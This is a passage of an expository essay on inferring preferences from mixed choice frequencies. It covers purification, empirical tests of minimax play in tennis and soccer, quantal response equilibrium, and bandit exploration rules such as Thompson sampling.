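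1. The agent compares 1 − q + εx for taking A with q for taking B. It takes A whenever x is above (2q − 1)/ε.
2. The opponent compares 3p + εy for guessing A with 7(1 − p) for guessing B. It guesses A whenever y is above (7 − 10p)/ε.
3. Each player's cut-off sets how often that player chooses A, which in turn sets the other player's cut-off. Solving the two conditions together gives p = (7 + ε²) / (10 + 2ε²).

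With ε = 0.1, the agent takes A whenever its mood x is above about −0.4, which happens 69.96% of the time. It never randomises and almost always has a strict preference, but nobody else can tell its behaviour from a 70/30 mix. As the bonuses shrink, p approaches 0.7. Harsanyi proved that the same thing happens in almost all finite games if the players' private bonuses are independent, a result called purification.

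This agent is a random utility maximiser like the ones in McFadden's models. Without an opponent, how often it chose A would depend on how much it liked A and how its moods were distributed. But the opponent adjusts how often it guesses A, here to 48% instead of half, until 70% of the agent's moods favour A. Small moods with a different distribution would lead to nearly the same 70/30 record, so the record still reflects the opponent's stakes.

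Osborne and Rubinstein criticise a similar idea, in which the private information has no effect on payoffs. They find it hard to believe that deliberate choices depend on irrelevant factors. Such behaviour would also be fragile. If a manager's decisions depended on what he ate for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could change how often he made each decision, and his rivals' expectations would then be wrong. Finally, anyone who relies on this interpretation should say what the hidden factors are, which people rarely do. The first objection doesn't apply to Harsanyi's moods, because they slightly affect the agent's payoffs, but the last one does.

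In an earlier essay, *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), Rubinstein argues that an equilibrium strategy describes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan optimal. In the guessing game, those considerations include what the opponent expects, so the strategy partly describes something outside the agent.

Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, try to combine two interpretations of mixing, as concealment and as an opponent's belief. In their model, each player privately assigns some probability to the opponent finding out its mixed strategy. In the zero-sum game with stakes of 3 and 7, suppose the opponent guesses A 70% of the time unless it has found out the agent's policy. Every policy then loses an average of 2.1 per round if it stays secret, but even a small chance of a leak can break this tie. If the agent thinks the chance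 is 1%, its average loss is 2.109 from always taking A and still 2.1 from mixing 70/30, so it has a strict reason to mix. In the full model, players who assign different probabilities to being found out may mix differently. The equilibrium probabilities therefore combine an agent's deliberate randomising with its opponent's uncertainty about which mix it is using. Reny and Robson show that some deliberate randomising remains whenever best replies form a cycle, as in the guessing game.

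### Do players equalise their success rates?

The theory predicts that when a player faces the same opponent repeatedly, each action in the mix will succeed equally often, and no choice will depend on earlier ones, because the opponent could exploit a pattern. Professional sport is a good place to test both predictions, since the players have practised for years and lose when opponents can anticipate their choices.

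Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, collected 3,026 first serves from ten matches between leading male tennis players. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way in anticipation. Each match contains four contests, because each of the two players serves from two sides of the court. In one of the 40 contests, Andre Agassi served to Pete Sampras's left 71% of the time in 1995, close to the frequency in the running example. Under the noise reading, left should have been his better serve, but he won 74% of the points after serving left and 81% after serving right. With only 55 serves, the difference could easily be chance.

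Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to a laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 25 pairs of people played a card game 105 times for a nickel a round. Each player should have played the joker 40% of the time. A test at the 5% level wrongly rejects the theory for about one in 20 players who follow it, so a few rejections are normal:

| | Tennis (40 contests) | O'Neill's card game (50 players) |
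|---|---|---|
| Equal success rejected | 1 (2 expected by chance) | 10 (2.5 expected) |
| Independence rejected | 5 (2 expected) | 15 (2.5 expected) |
| Independence rejected for switching too often | 3 | 13 |

Whether a server wins equally often with serves to the left and right depends on how the receiver mixes. Walker and Wooders give hypothetical numbers in which a serve to the left wins 58% of points if the receiver leans left and 79% if the receiver leans right, while a serve to the right wins 73% and 49%. If the receiver leans left on two points in three, both serves win 65% of the time, and the server could use any mix and do equally well. Testing whether the server's own frequencies are right would require comparing the receiver's results after leaning each way, but the data don't record the lean. The tennis results therefore support the claim that players are indifferent, but do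 not test the inference from a server's frequencies to the receiver's stakes.

A test on forty contests can also miss small departures from equal win rates. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from 3,172 matches. In simulations with 7,000 contests, its test had an 85% chance of detecting receivers who leaned left 65% of the time instead of the equilibrium 66.7%. Men still passed the test. On first serves from one side of the court, for example, they won 65.0% of points after serving left and 64.7% after serving right. The test has a random component, and in 10,000 runs on the men's first serves it rejected equality once.

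For women's first serves, the test rejected equality in 45% of runs. Equality held when the receiver was in the higher-ranked half of the sample and clearly failed when she was in the lower half. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that because men serve faster, a man who receives badly is easier to exploit and may never reach the top tournaments.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, reach a different conclusion. When they include serves aimed at the receiver's body and let a serve's chance of success depend on the score and the two previous first serves, they reject the hypothesis that a player's different serves succeed equally often for most elite servers. Playing the best response to Novak Djokovic's existing habits would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game from 71% to 91.5%. They don't recommend it, because Djokovic would eventually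 notice and adapt. In their best-fitting model, servers choose almost optimally given their beliefs about each serve's chance of success, but those beliefs are wrong. If so, a server may be indifferent between two serves that are not equally good, and an observer who inferred his goals from the true success rates would mistake the effect of a false belief for a preference.

Penalty kicks in soccer have the advantage that the goalkeeper's choice is visible. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Professional Sports and Mixed Strategies*, give scoring rates based on 1,417 professional kicks:

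| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker goes left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker goes right | 93% | 70% |

At these rates the kicker should go right 62% of the time, even though he would score about 80% of the time on either side. He should go right more often because a goalkeeper who guesses correctly saves only 30% of shots there, against 42% on the left.

The kicks come from Palacios-Huerta (2003), whose *Professionals play minimax* found that players' success rates were equal across their choices and that each choice was independent of earlier ones. Gauriot and colleagues add that he studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each, and rejected equal scoring rates for only two kickers. But they point out that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so his analysis pools games with different equilibria. They also describe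 a study by Chiappori, Levitt and Groseclose of 459 kicks in the French and Italian leagues. It confirmed the theory's prediction that kickers aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. Among 27 kickers with at least five kicks, it rejected equal scoring rates for five at the 10% level, when 2.7 rejections would be expected by chance.

Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, avoided the pooling problem by having the same pairs of junior players face each other repeatedly, and found results consistent with the theory. By contrast, Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, found that professionals in major-league baseball and American football deviated from it.

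### Why people switch too often

If an agent mixes A and B 70/30 and each choice is independent, it chooses B 30% of the time even right after a B. Most people trying to be unpredictable would repeat B less often. In O'Neill's experiment, nearly all the players who failed the independence test had too many runs (unbroken strings of the same choice), which means they switched too often. Walker and Wooders connect this with a large body of psychological research, which finds that people who try to produce random sequences also switch too often. They avoid repeating a choice several times because it looks like a pattern, and this makes their next choice easier to guess.

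Expert tennis players also switch between left and right too often when serving. In the data of Gauriot and colleagues, a man who serves left and right equally often overall, and has just served right, will serve right again with probability 0.418. For a woman, the probability is 0.341. A receiver who knew this could expect the next serve to go left well over half the time. Higher-ranked men switch less excessively, but rank makes no detectable difference among women.

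Practice may explain part of the gap between tennis players and laboratory subjects. Subjects can learn the rules of a card game in minutes, but learning to play it unpredictably takes much longer, and a nickel is a small incentive. In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) brought professional players into the laboratory to play a game with the same structure as one from their sport. The players' choices were close to equilibrium and serially independent, in sharp contrast with those of students. The result is disputed. Gauriot and colleagues note that Levitt, List and Reiley could not replicate it, and that Wooders reanalysed the original data and argued that they were inconsistent with equilibrium.

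In tennis, some of the switching may not be a mistake. Anderson and colleagues point out that a serve may work better, or a receiver may return it better, when it goes to the same place as the previous one, an effect they call muscle memory. If repeating a serve helps the receiver, the server's best mix depends on where the last serve went, and the directions will be correlated even in equilibrium. The server then has a separate mix for each recent history, and an overall 70/30 record is the average of those mixes. Applying the indifference condition to that average could give the wrong stakes even if the server played perfectly.

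## How does quantal response equilibrium read noisy play in games?

A player's mistakes can change what the opponent should do. If a penalty kicker too often picks the side where he scores more easily, the goalkeeper should dive that way more often, which makes that side less attractive to the kicker. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE), introduced by McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, is the standard model of games between players who make mistakes and expect mistakes from each other. In QRE, each player takes better actions more often than worse ones, without always taking the best, and correctly anticipates how often the others will take each action. Most applications use softmax for the noisy choice, with an inverse temperature that is written λ in game theory papers and β here.

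### One game solved

Row chooses A or B while Column chooses Left or Right. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability that Row plays A, and q the probability that Column plays Left. Then A earns Row 4q on average and B earns 1 − q, while Left earns Column 1 − p and Right earns p. So

A's advantage for Row = 5q − 1

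Left's advantage for Column = 1 − 2p

In the Nash equilibrium both advantages are zero, which gives q = 0.2 and p = 0.5. In a softmax QRE the advantages need not be zero, but they must produce the same probabilities that went into calculating them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(5q − 1)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(1 − 2p)))

For β = 1, we can find the equilibrium by starting with Column playing Left half the time. A's advantage is then 1.5, so Row plays A 82% of the time. Column responds by cutting Left to 35%, which lowers A's advantage, and Row cuts A to 68%. The adjustments shrink until Row plays A 72% of the time and Column plays Left 39% of the time. Row's expected payoff is then 1.56 from A and 0.61 from B, and a softmax player with β = 1 and an advantage of 0.95 does choose A 72% of the time.

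Other values of β give other equilibria:

| β | Row plays A | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 70% | 43% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 2.5 | 70% | 27% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Nash | 50% | 20% |

As β increases, Row plays A more often and then less often, so a 70/30 record fits two different levels of noise. Row may be fairly careless and have a lot to gain from A (an advantage of 1.13), or be more careful and have less to gain (0.34). We can tell which from Column's record, because a careful Column plays Left much less often. Without an opponent, the 70/30 record determined only the product of β and the utility gap, but here the payoffs are known, and the two players' records together determine β.

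A player's own payoffs affect how often it plays each action under QRE, but not in this game's Nash equilibrium. If Row's payoff of 4 rises to 9, Row still plays A half the time in the Nash equilibrium, because only that keeps Column indifferent, and Column plays Left less often, 10% of the time. In the QRE with β = 1, Row's share of A rises from 72% to 89%. A noisy Column plays Left less than half the time only if Left has the lower expected payoff, which requires Row to play A more than half the time.

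### Do people's own payoffs change how they mix?

Jack Ochs ran an experiment on this question in 1995, using the game above with a top payoff of 1, 4 or 9. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reports that sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, keeping the same role but changing opponents at random. Row players chose A more often when its payoff was higher. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found the same in 2000 with cash payoffs. The table combines averages of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's sessions, taken from Goeree and colleagues, with Ochs's frequencies for the game with a payoff of 4. *Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) gives Ochs's frequencies by block of rounds. The Nash prediction for A is 50% in every case.

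| Game | Row's payoffs at (A, Left) and (B, Right) | Column's payoff for a mismatch | A, observed | Left, Nash | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, first 52 rounds | 4 and 1 | 1 | 56% | 20% | 35% |
| McKelvey and others, D | 40¢ and 10¢ | 10¢ | 55% | 20% | 33% |
| McKelvey and others, A | 90¢ and 10¢ | 10¢ | 64% | 10% | 23% |
| McKelvey and others, B | 90¢ and 10¢ | 40¢ | 63% | 10% | 25% |
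| McKelvey and others, C | 360¢ and 40¢ | 40¢ | 59% | 10% | 26% |

Both players depart from Nash in the direction QRE predicts. The effect didn't quickly disappear with practice. In Ochs's game, the share of A rose from 53% in the first sixteen rounds to 57% and then 61% in the next two blocks, although it fell to 46% in the last four rounds that Turocy reports. Later work also cites *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) for the own-payoff effect.

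But softmax QRE exaggerates the effect. Turocy's best fits for Ochs's first two blocks have Row playing A about 61% of the time, more than people did. Goeree and colleagues think the reason is risk aversion. They set the utility of a payoff x to x^(1 − r), and estimated r to be between 0.42 and 0.44 in three separate sets of experiments. With r = 0.43, winning 4 is worth only 2.2 times as much as winning 1. In the worked example with β = 1, this lowers the share of the time Row plays A in the QRE from 72% to 61%.

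Risk aversion couldn't produce the own-payoff effect without noise, because Column only ever wins one prize or nothing, and Row must still play A half the time to keep Column indifferent. But noise without risk aversion doesn't explain how people play either. Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which Column could choose a safe action, paying 160 or 200 cents, or a risky one, paying 10 or 370. They proved that in any QRE with the usual symmetric errors, players who care only about average winnings choose the safe action at most half the time. Column players chose it about 65% of the time, and more than half the time in all six sessions. When the same people chose between lotteries with no opponent, their choices implied an r of 0.31, which gives the risk-aversion explanation some independent support. However, Ochs paid people in lottery tickets, which in theory removes the effect of risk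 aversion, and the estimate of r for his data is still 0.42. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets didn't work as intended. The estimate could also reflect some other reason why people respond weakly to a large prize.

### Errors that fit any behaviour

A good fit is less impressive if the model could have fitted anything. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that, without strong restrictions on the errors, QRE can match any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some chance of being played. Their result also covers an agent with no opponent, so the 70/30 record can illustrate it. Suppose that A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, so the agent takes the worse option 70% of the time. The following errors, adapted from an example in Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*,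 explain the record perfectly:

- B has no error. A's error is +2 with probability 0.7 and −4.67 with probability 0.3, which averages zero.
- A therefore seems to be worth 3 on 70% of occasions and −3.67 on the rest. The agent always takes the option that seems better, and so takes A 70% of the time.

The same result is possible when A's and B's errors have the same distribution, as long as the errors can be correlated. Suppose B's error is a random point on a circle 6.67 units around, and A's error is the point 2 units further on. Each error is equally likely to fall anywhere on the circle. A's error is larger by 2 unless the extra distance carries it past the starting point, which happens 30% of the time. So the agent again takes A 70% of the time, even though A is worth less.

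In a laboratory the researcher sets the payoffs, so the theorem mainly limits what the researcher can conclude from a good fit. It matters more when the observer is trying to learn the payoffs. Haile and colleagues point out that if any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, the frequencies from one game contain no information about the payoffs. Softmax avoids this by assuming that errors are independent and have the same distribution for every action. Those assumptions can rule out many outcomes, though in some games they rule out very few.

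### Regular QRE

In reply, Goeree and colleagues restricted how choice probabilities respond to expected payoffs instead of specifying the error distribution. In a regular QRE, every action has a positive probability, and the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising one action's expected payoff while holding the others fixed makes that action more likely (responsiveness). Within a game, an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff (monotonicity). Errors rigged to make the agent favor the worse option violate monotonicity.

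These rules make definite predictions without any formula for the noise. In the worked example, suppose Row plays A less than half the time. Left is then better for Column, so Column plays it more than half the time. But A is better for Row whenever Left is more likely than 20%, so Row would play A more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Regular QREs can only have A at 50% or more and Left between 20% and 50%. This region covers 15% of all possible pairs of frequencies. Ochs's overall averages of 56% for A and 35% for Left fall within it. His last block, with 46% and 29%, falls outside it, but consists of only four rounds.

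The own-payoff effect also follows, meaning that Row plays A more often when Row's payoff of 4 rises. If Row did not, Column would have no reason to play Left less often, so the higher payoff would increase A's advantage. By responsiveness, Row would then play A more often, which contradicts the assumption.

Velez and Brown (2019), in *Empirical equilibrium*, note that the most popular models for analysing experiments satisfy a version of monotonicity, in which an action can be more frequent than another only if its average payoff is higher. But even independent normal errors can violate monotonicity if their variances differ. Goeree and colleagues consider three options worth 1, 2 and 3, with an error variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others. The agent takes the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never, so an observer who ranked the options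 by frequency would wrongly place the worst above the middle one. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

### The same errors in several games

Haile and colleagues recommend testing QRE by changing the payoffs and assuming that the errors stay the same, which they call invariance. With two actions, A and B, the player must then choose A at least as often in the game where its expected advantage over B is larger.

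*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2018) extends this to any number of actions using a property called cyclic monotonicity. Let V be the expected payoff a player gets from a game, counting the errors as part of the payoffs. When the payoffs change, the player could keep making the same choices as before, so V must rise by at least the average change in the actions' expected payoffs, weighted by how often the player chose each action before the change. In a series of games that ends with the game it started with, V returns to its starting value, so the sum of these weighted changes cannot be positive. A researcher can check this without knowing the distribution of the errors.

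Games B and C in the table above show how the prediction can fail. At Column's observed frequencies, A's advantage for Row was 14.5 cents in game B and 62 cents in game C. If money were utility and β stayed the same, a softmax player who chose A 63% of the time in game B would choose it 91% of the time in game C. People chose it 59% of the time in game C. The small drop could be chance, since the four sessions of game B alone ranged from 57% to 69%, but the large predicted rise did not occur. Goeree and colleagues argue that risk aversion can account for this. Alternatively, invariance may be false. As they point out in their 2005 paper, a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. Haile and colleagues observe that many studies estimate a new β for each set of payoffs, which makes the test much weaker.

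Melo and colleagues ran an experiment with several games of this type. They firmly rejected QRE for the pooled data, but for more than half of the subjects, they couldn't reject it using that person's data alone. Differences between people may explain the contrast, since a mixture of people who each follow a QRE needn't look like one. Each person's record is also much shorter than the pooled data, so the test is less likely to detect a violation in it.

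### Noise in beliefs

Players in a QRE know exactly how likely each of the opponent's actions is, and the noise enters when they evaluate or choose their own actions. In a noisy belief equilibrium, which Friedman (2019) studies, players' beliefs instead vary randomly around the opponent's true action frequencies, and players always take the best action given their current belief.

To see how this changes the worked example, suppose that each player misjudges the odds by a random factor, which exceeds any positive number x with probability 1/(1 + x). The factor is then as likely to be above 1 as below it. Row plays A whenever the odds of Left against Right seem better than 1 to 4, and Column plays Left whenever the odds of A against B seem worse than even. In equilibrium, Row plays A two thirds of the time and Column plays Left one third of the time:

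1. The true odds of Left are 1 to 2. Row plays A if the factor is above 1/2, which has probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3.
2. The true odds of A are 2 to 1. Column plays Left if the factor is below 1/2, which has probability 1/3.

These frequencies are fairly close to the 72% and 39% of the softmax QRE. The own-payoff effect appears here too, as Row's share of A rises to 75% if the payoff of 4 becomes 9. But the two models predict different effects from multiplying all payoffs by ten. For softmax players, this is the same as multiplying β by ten, and Row's share of A falls to 57%. With noisy beliefs, the frequencies stay the same because scaling the payoffs doesn't change the best action for any given belief. This is consistent with the small difference between games B and C, where only the scale of Row's payoffs changed.

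If the noise is in beliefs, Row's 67% is how often Row thinks A is better. It doesn't measure how much better, and multiplying Row's payoffs by any positive number wouldn't change it. An observer who used softmax would still calculate a utility gap from the 67%.

Asking players what they believe can help separate the two kinds of noise. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, players in different roles had different biases in their beliefs, although everyone saw and played the same games. Friedman argues that more asymmetric payoffs make a player think more strategically. The biases contradict the simplest noisy-belief model, which assumes that beliefs are scattered around the truth.

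Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *S Equilibrium*, also asked for beliefs, and rejected QRE's assumption that they are correct in every game they report. In one game, both players chose among R, B and Y, with the following payoffs for the player choosing the row:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 |

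People chose B 88% of the time and R and Y 6% each. Against opponents who play like that, B and Y both earn 95.2 on average, so in a regular QRE they would be equally common. But on average, people expected their opponents to play R 25% of the time, B 52% and Y 23%. Given those beliefs, B is the best choice, with an expected payoff of 81.6 against 81.2 for Y. That small advantage can't by itself explain why B was almost fifteen times as common as Y. Individual beliefs varied around the average, and some of that variation may matter.

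Goeree and García-Pola also object that researchers using QRE often choose the response function after seeing the data, so a fit that looks precise is the best of a large set of predictions. Assessing the fit fairly would require counting how many outcomes the whole set could have matched.

### Populations of rational players

QRE can model people who make no mistakes. Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, treat each player as a population of people who share the same basic payoffs but have private quirks. As with Harsanyi's private moods, each person does what is best given their own quirk, and nobody needs to randomise. Everyone knows how common each quirk is, but not who has it. This is the original version of QRE, which adds explicit errors to payoffs. Liu and Maccheroni contrast it with regular QRE,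 which they interpret as a model of people with fixed utilities and limited rationality.

But how would the members of one population know what the other will do? Liu and Maccheroni ask how far people could get by reasoning from the distribution of quirks and the knowledge that everyone is rational. In the worked example with β = 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Even if nobody in the Column population played Left, 27% of the Row population would like A enough to play it. If everyone played Left, 98% would. So the share playing A is between 27% and 98%.
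2. Knowing this, the Column population can rule out many of its own possible responses. The share playing Left must be between 28% and 61%.
3. That narrows the share playing A to between 59% and 89%, which in turn narrows Left to between 32% and 45%.

Continuing in this way leads to 72% and 39%, so reasoning alone is enough to reach the QRE. But with 9 in place of 4 and quirks corresponding to β = 5, Liu and Maccheroni find that the lower limits stay very close to zero, so the reasoning rules out almost nothing. The population would then need another source of correct beliefs, such as experience of past play.

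### Estimating payoffs and noise together

Inverse game theory tries to recover players' payoffs from their behaviour. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) estimate payoffs and β together in zero-sum games. They derive the softmax equations from a bonus for spread-out choice probabilities, but the estimation would work the same way if the equations described errors.

The zero-sum guessing game can illustrate the method, with a and b again standing for what the opponent gains by correctly guessing A and B. Suppose the agent chooses A 70% of the time and the opponent guesses A 50% of the time. Taking the logarithm of each player's choice ratio turns the softmax equations into linear ones:

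agent: ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.5βb − 0.5βa

opponent: ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.7βa − 0.3βb

The solution is βa = 1.27 and βb = 2.97, so the stakes are in the ratio 3 to 7. If the stakes are 3 and 7, β is 0.42. But stakes of 30 and 70 with a β of 0.042 give the same play, so having an opponent doesn't remove the scale problem that arises for a single agent.

Virk and colleagues therefore have to normalise the payoffs. They describe the payoffs with reward parameters, here a and b, and assume that the squares of these parameters add up to a known number, usually 1. In the example, this gives a = 0.39, b = 0.92 and β = 3.2. If the assumed number is wrong, the estimates of a, b and β have the wrong scale, but the ratio of a to b is unaffected.

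At least one player must also favour some actions over others, because if both play all their actions equally often, the payoffs could all be zero. The equations must also contain enough independent information to determine all the reward parameters. Two players with two actions each provide only two equations, so one such game can't identify more than two parameters. The example works because the observer knows that the agent loses nothing on a wrong guess and that the game is zero-sum. It also assumes that both players' noise is softmax with the same β. Without a restriction like this, the theorem of Haile and colleagues applies and the ratio of 3 to 7 can't be recovered either.

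## What do choice frequencies reveal if the agent is exploring?

An agent that doesn't yet know what A and B are worth can find out by trying them. If exploration explains its 70/30 record, the agent made at least some of its B choices to gain information, perhaps while believing that A was better. Its choice frequencies then depend on what it still has to learn as well as on what it wants.

### Why take an option that looks worse?

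Suppose that A always pays 5. B also pays the same amount every time, but the agent doesn't know whether that amount is 10 or 0, and gives 10 a probability of 0.4. B is therefore worth 4 on average, and an agent with only one choice left should take A. With N choices left, it could try B once, stay with it if it pays 10, and otherwise return to A:

always A = 5N

B first = 0.4 × 10N + 0.6 × 5(N − 1) = 7N − 3

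With two choices left, trying B first is worth 11 and always taking A is worth 10. With ten left, the values are 67 and 50. The agent therefore tries B first, even though it expects A to give a higher reward on that choice. An observer who assumed the agent picked the option with the higher expected reward would wrongly conclude that it expected more from B.

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes the Gittins index policy as the best solution for an agent that has a prior over the payoffs and discounts future payoffs over an endless series of choices. The policy gives each option a number that combines its estimated payoff with the value of learning more about it, then takes the option with the highest number, so its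 choices aren't random. But *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020) notes that nobody can compute the perfect balance between payoff and learning except in the simplest problems. People and programs therefore need simpler rules, some of which use chance.

### What is random in each exploration rule

The simplest exploration rule is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy). In the two-option version Fox describes in *Exploration*, the agent takes the option with the higher estimated value with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. This has the same mathematical form as the tremble model of error, but here the agent chooses the lower-valued option deliberately. Boltzmann exploration is softmax choice applied to the agent's current estimates. The agent tries a slightly worse option often and a much worse one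 rarely, regardless of how well it knows either.

An information bonus does account for this. The agent adds a bonus to each option's estimated value and takes the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the agent knows less about. In the upper confidence bound (UCB) version, it is the width of a confidence interval around the estimate. The agent never randomises, but it alternates between options because trying one shrinks its bonus. Suppose the bonus is c/√n after n tries. If an agent has taken A 70 times and B 30 times, and is now close to switching between them, its value estimate for A must be higher than its estimate for B by about c/√30 − c/√70 = 0.063c.

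Under Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis about the payoffs, with probability equal to its credence in it, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It therefore takes each action with probability equal to its credence that the action is best.

| Rule | What is random | What 70/30 implies |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Whether the agent departs from its favourite | A looks better, and ε = 0.3 |
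| Boltzmann | The choice, with odds that depend on estimated values | A looks better by 0.85/β |
| Information bonus of c/√n | Nothing | After 100 choices, A looks better by about 0.063c |
| Thompson sampling | The hypothesis the agent acts on | The agent is 70% confident that A is better |

An agent can also combine these rules. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* reports that people use some ε-greedy exploration, which ignores value, alongside more elaborate strategies.

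### Reading 70/30 under Thompson sampling

Suppose the agent's beliefs about the average payoffs of A and B are independent normal distributions with means m_A and m_B, each with standard deviation σ. The difference between one draw from each has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so

P(A) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / (√2 × σ))

For this to equal 0.7, the gap in means must be 0.52 × √2 × σ, or 0.74σ. Thurstone's model of error gives the same equation, but with the size of the agent's errors in the denominator instead of the agent's uncertainty. An observer may be able to work out the agent's uncertainty, but usually can't measure the size of its errors.

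For example, suppose that each option's payoffs have a standard deviation of 10 points and the agent began with no opinion. After n tries of an option, σ is 10/√n. If the agent has tried each option four times, σ is 5, and a 70% chance of taking A implies that its estimate for A is 3.7 points higher than its estimate for B. If the estimates stay the same, the probability of taking A rises to 85% after 16 tries of each option and 98% after 64. In practice the agent will have tried A more often than B, so the two uncertainties will differ. *Dopamine encoding of novelty* gives the general formula, which replaces √2 × σ with the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties.

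Multiplying every payoff by ten would multiply both the gap and σ by ten and leave the frequencies unchanged. An observer who sees the agent choose A 70% of the time therefore can't tell how much is at stake without knowing σ. With two options, the more frequent choice has the higher estimate, but *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* notes that with three or more, the most frequent choice need not have the highest. Suppose the agent is sure that A pays 0.1, and believes that B and C each pay 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. It takes A 54% of the time when B is the only alternative. When C is available too, it takes A 29% of the time and the others 35% each, which also violates IIA.

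Because the probabilities sharpen with experience, the order of choices matters. A Thompson sampler facing steady payoffs may reach an overall 70/30 record by taking A half the time at first and nearly always at the end, but is very unlikely to stay at 70/30 for a thousand choices. If payoffs drift, old evidence goes out of date, the agent stays uncertain, and the mixture can persist. A faulty model of the payoffs can also stop an agent from settling. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) shows that LinUCB, a widely used information-bonus algorithm that assumes payoffs depend linearly on the circumstances, may never converge when they don't. Rules that respond smoothly to the estimates, such as Boltzmann exploration with a low β, are more likely to converge.

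### Probability matching

A 70/30 record can also arise where there is nothing to gain by exploring. Suppose a lamp flashes red on 70% of trials and green on the rest, in no order, and a person earns a prize for each correct prediction. The person sees the flash whatever they predicted, so predicting green brings no extra information. Always predicting red is right 70% of the time. A person who instead predicts red on 70% of trials, which psychologists call probability matching, is right less often:

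0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Thompson sampling also turns a probability into a frequency, but it uses the probability that an option is best, not the probability that an outcome will occur. A Thompson sampler would draw a hypothesis about how often the lamp flashes red, and predict red if that rate were above one half. After 100 flashes, 70 of them red, it would be more than 99.9% sure that red was the more common colour, and would almost never predict green. The matcher behaves as if it imagined a single flash, based on its beliefs, and predicted that colour. This could be an easy way to use beliefs that are hard to consult directly, and a little more effort would improve it. An agent that imagined three flashes and predicted the majority colour would say red 78% of the time instead of 70%.

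Plain error can produce nearly the same choice frequencies as probability matching, and Tomov and colleagues describe softmax as closely related to matching. Suppose the lamp flashes red on 70% of trials and a prediction's utility is its chance of being right. Red's utility is then higher by 0.4, and a softmax agent with β of 2.1 predicts red 70% of the time, as a matcher would. With the same β, both would predict red 60% of the time if the lamp flashed red on 60% of trials. If it flashed red on 90% of trials, the matcher would predict red 90% of the time and the softmax agent 84%.

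The person may also be looking for a pattern. Any pattern that fits the past flashes must contain about 70% red, so someone who tries out one pattern after another will predict red about 70% of the time. If the order is random, this is 12 percentage points less accurate than always predicting red, but finding a real pattern could raise accuracy to 100%. A pattern searcher's predictions should depend on the most recent flashes, and the search should stop if the person becomes convinced that a fair random device controls the lamp. Someone who instead samples each prediction from their beliefs about the next flash would keep predicting red about 70% of the time even then.

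An observer would draw different conclusions in each case. If the person is sampling single flashes, the 70% is their estimate of how often red occurs. If they are making softmax errors, the 70% reflects both that estimate and how careful they are. If they are searching for patterns, they may not believe in a fixed probability of red at all.

### Do people vary more when information is worth more?

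Exploration differs from ordinary error in that it is useful only when the agent has later choices to improve. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) used this difference to design an experiment now called the Horizon Task. In each game, a participant chooses between two slot machines whose average payoffs stay fixed until the game ends. The experimenter dictates the first four plays, and the participant then has either one free choice or six. The researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games, because at that point participants have seen the same number of plays and differ only in how much they can use new information.

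The four dictated plays separate two ways of exploring. In some games, participants see one machine once and the other three times. If they choose the less familiar machine more often in long games than in short ones, they are seeking information, which is called directed exploration. In other games they see each machine twice, so neither offers more information. If they choose the machine with the lower average more often in long games, their choices have become more variable, which is called random exploration. Both increased with the horizon, and Wilson and colleagues concluded that people can control their variability and use it to explore. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* adds evidence that the two are distinct.

 

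In that experiment, magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain affected directed exploration but not random exploration.

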